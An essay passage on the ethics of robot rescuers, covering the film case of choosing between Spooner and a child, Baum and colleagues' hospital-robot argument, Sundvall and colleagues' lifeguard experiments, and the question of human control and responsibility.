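A policy that would save the most lives in theory may fail if people won't accept help from the machine that follows it. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, make this argument with a hospital robot that looks after up to three patients and has to return to a charging station before its battery runs out. One patient needs resuscitation now. The robot has enough power to do it, but would then be stranded and unable to answer later calls, some of which will probably be just as urgent.

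Suppose two later patients would each have an 80% chance of needing the robot, and it would revive anyone it reached. Leaving to recharge would then save an expected 1.6 lives, while staying would save one. A robot that maximises expected survivors would therefore leave the dying patient and recharge.

Baum and colleagues think that some ethicists would call this wrong. They expect even those who approve to agree that nobody should build such a robot, because people who saw it leave would not trust it. They conclude that designers need explicit rules against certain acts, since adjusting the utilities won't always prevent a case like this.

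This is an argument, not an experimental result, and Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a machine able to reason fully about morality could include the effect on trust in its utilities. A designer could try to include it too. If leaving children behind would make people refuse robot help later, with an expected loss of L lives, then going to Spooner scores 0.45 − L and going to Sarah scores 0.11. The robot should go to Sarah if L is above 0.34, even if both lives count equally. But nobody has a good estimate of L, so a designer could choose a value to justify either rescue.

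It isn't clear which rescue would damage trust more. The hospital robot abandons a patient for people who may never need it, whereas the robot in the river pulls out a man drowning in front of it. Leaving a child to die could horrify the public, as it did Spooner. But if robots always went to the child in accidents like this one, both people would die 89% of the time, compared with 55% if robots always went to the adult. Families of men with good odds of survival might then lose trust in robots too.

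There is also evidence that people sometimes trust a machine more when it favours the greater good. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), Starr and colleagues studied robot and human advisers in a version of the trolley problem, where someone can sacrifice one person to save several. According to Sundvall and colleagues, participants found the robot more trustworthy and reliable when it recommended the sacrifice. Advice about a runaway trolley differs greatly from a rescue at sea, but the result suggests that maximising utility doesn't always reduce people's trust in a robot.

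### How people judge robot rescuers

Sundvall and colleagues have the most relevant data on rescues. They ran seven controlled experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, and an open web survey that drew about 19,000. In most trolley problems, the choice is between acting to save more lives and doing nothing, so a dislike of robots that do nothing could explain people's answers. But in their boating scenario, the lifeguard acts either way, saving either a fisherman or the two drunken motorboaters who hit him.

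In Study 1, 216 Finnish speakers each rated one of the two rescues on a seven-point scale of moral approval. Saving the fisherman scored about one point higher than saving the motorboaters when the lifeguard was a robot, but only about 0.3 points higher when the lifeguard was human, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The researchers then varied the robot's appearance and intelligence. In one experiment, a human-like android could think for itself and a floating drone only followed its program. Participants judged the android most harshly for saving the drunken motorboaters. In the next experiment, the researchers swapped the robots' abilities, and participants judged both robots more harshly for saving the motorboaters than for saving the fisherman. Appearance and intelligence both seem to matter, so an android like the film's might face harsher judgement than a rescue drone.

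The web survey, hosted by the Finnish broadcaster Yleisradio, asked only about a robot. Respondents rated how acceptable each rescue would be from 1 to 7, first with drunken motorboaters and then with a collision caused by engine trouble.

| Cause of the accident | Saving the fisherman | Saving the two motorboaters |
|---|---|---|
| Drunken motorboaters | 6.32 | 2.94 |
| Engine trouble | 4.93 | 5.10 |

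When nobody was to blame, the preference for the fisherman disappeared, but the preference for saving two people over one was tiny. Everyone answered the questions in the same order, which may have affected the second pair of ratings.

Study 5 tested the same point with 915 participants and a human lifeguard for comparison. The people in danger had either all been drunk or all been careful. Participants now clearly preferred saving the two motorboaters. They rated the robot about half a point more harshly than the human for saving the lone fisherman, but rated the robot and the human almost the same for saving the motorboaters.

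Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people expect robots and humans to follow the same moral standards, but judge a robot more severely when it breaks the standard that stands out most. The University of Helsinki announced the research under the title *Robots as rescuers are not allowed to make mistakes*, which overstates the findings. Participants rated the robot lifeguard modestly worse than the human one, by about 0.3 of a standard deviation, when it saved the guilty, and there was no reliable difference when it saved the innocent.

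The researchers suggest that people may expect a robot to be more rational than a human, or may find it harder to sympathise with a robot that has to make a painful choice. They also point out that a human lifeguard risks drowning, and that a robot may need to outperform humans to justify its use. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

The results count somewhat against the view that a robot should never calculate. Participants in Study 5 approved of a robot that saved two people instead of one, and disapproved when it didn't. But the studies measured reactions to what the robot chose, not how it chose, so they don't show whether people would object to a robot that compared percentages.

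They also varied guilt, numbers and a victim's social status, but never age or the chance of survival, so they did not test the film's case. Their general finding is consistent with either verdict on the film. People should condemn the robot more than a human for trying to save Spooner if "save the child" is the standard that stands out, but for trying to save Sarah if that standard is "save whoever is likelier to live". A brief search found no later experiment that varies age or odds of survival in a robot's rescue decision.

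### Leaving the decision to a human

*Public Perspectives on Robot Intervention* (Mital, Gnisa and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest newer work, a public exhibit in Karlsruhe. Visitors considered four situations and wrote comments on coloured notes. In one situation, a child runs into traffic, and a robot can stop the child or tell the parents. In another, a young woman and an elderly man both need urgent care during a pandemic, and a robot can decide who goes first or wait for a doctor.

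Many visitors wanted the robot to stop the child at once. For the hospital situation, several said that humans should make any choice between lives. Others said that all lives are equal and the robot should try to save both patients, and a few suggested considering the patients' family roles or contribution to society. The exhibit produced only 65 notes across the four situations, and visitors used the colours too inconsistently for Mital and colleagues to count votes. The comments therefore show the kinds of reasons people give, but not how common they are.

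The river case is both an emergency, in which a robot should act at once, and a choice between lives, which some people would leave to a human. Mukerji mentions a more general reason for keeping the choice from robots. If ethics isn't computable, as the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle may be taken to suggest, then no robot can fully capture human moral reasoning, and arguably none should make morally significant choices. That is a good reason for a robot to wait when a doctor is in the next room, but at the river, a robot that declined to choose because it might choose badly would let both people drown.

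Asking a remote operator can also do more harm than good. Suppose the operator gives Sarah's life a weight of 5 and Spooner's a weight of 1, and waiting for an answer cuts Sarah's chance of survival from 11% to 7% and Spooner's from 45% to 30%. The operator sends the robot to Sarah, for a score of 0.35. If the robot had gone straight to Spooner without asking, it would have scored 0.45 by the operator's own weights. It can get the best score, 0.55, only if it has the weights before the accident and goes to Sarah immediately. When there is no time to ask, people have to exercise control earlier, when they set the policy.

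The robot could instead start towards one person and let the operator redirect it. This saves time when the operator agrees, but an operator who has a few seconds to read two percentages on a screen may accept the robot's choice by default. Mital and colleagues cite research on this "control problem", in which people come to rely too heavily on a machine's decisions. The operator would then take the blame for a decision that the designer had effectively made.

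People should be held responsible for the choices they had a real chance to make. If Sarah died because the company gave her life a weight of 1, the company and any public body that required that weight should answer for it. If she died because a faulty sensor reported 11% when her true chance was 60%, we should ask who built the sensor and who failed to test it. An operator who had time to consider the case and overrode the robot should answer for the override. None of them is less responsible merely because the robot carried out the last step.

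Baum and colleagues want machines to be able to explain their decisions partly because an explanation can help investigators distinguish deliberate misconduct from a malfunction. An explanation may do less to build trust. Spooner knows both survival percentages and why the robot chose him, but he still distrusts robots.

Spooner had already decided who should be rescued. His shout was an order to save Sarah, but it can also be understood as a refusal of his own rescue. Doctors in many countries must respect a competent adult's refusal of life-saving treatment, even if they think the refusal is a mistake. A designer would have to decide whether a man trapped in a sinking car is calm enough to refuse rescue, and whether a robot can tell. If the robot had accepted Spooner's refusal, it would have had only Sarah left to save and no need to compare her chances with his.
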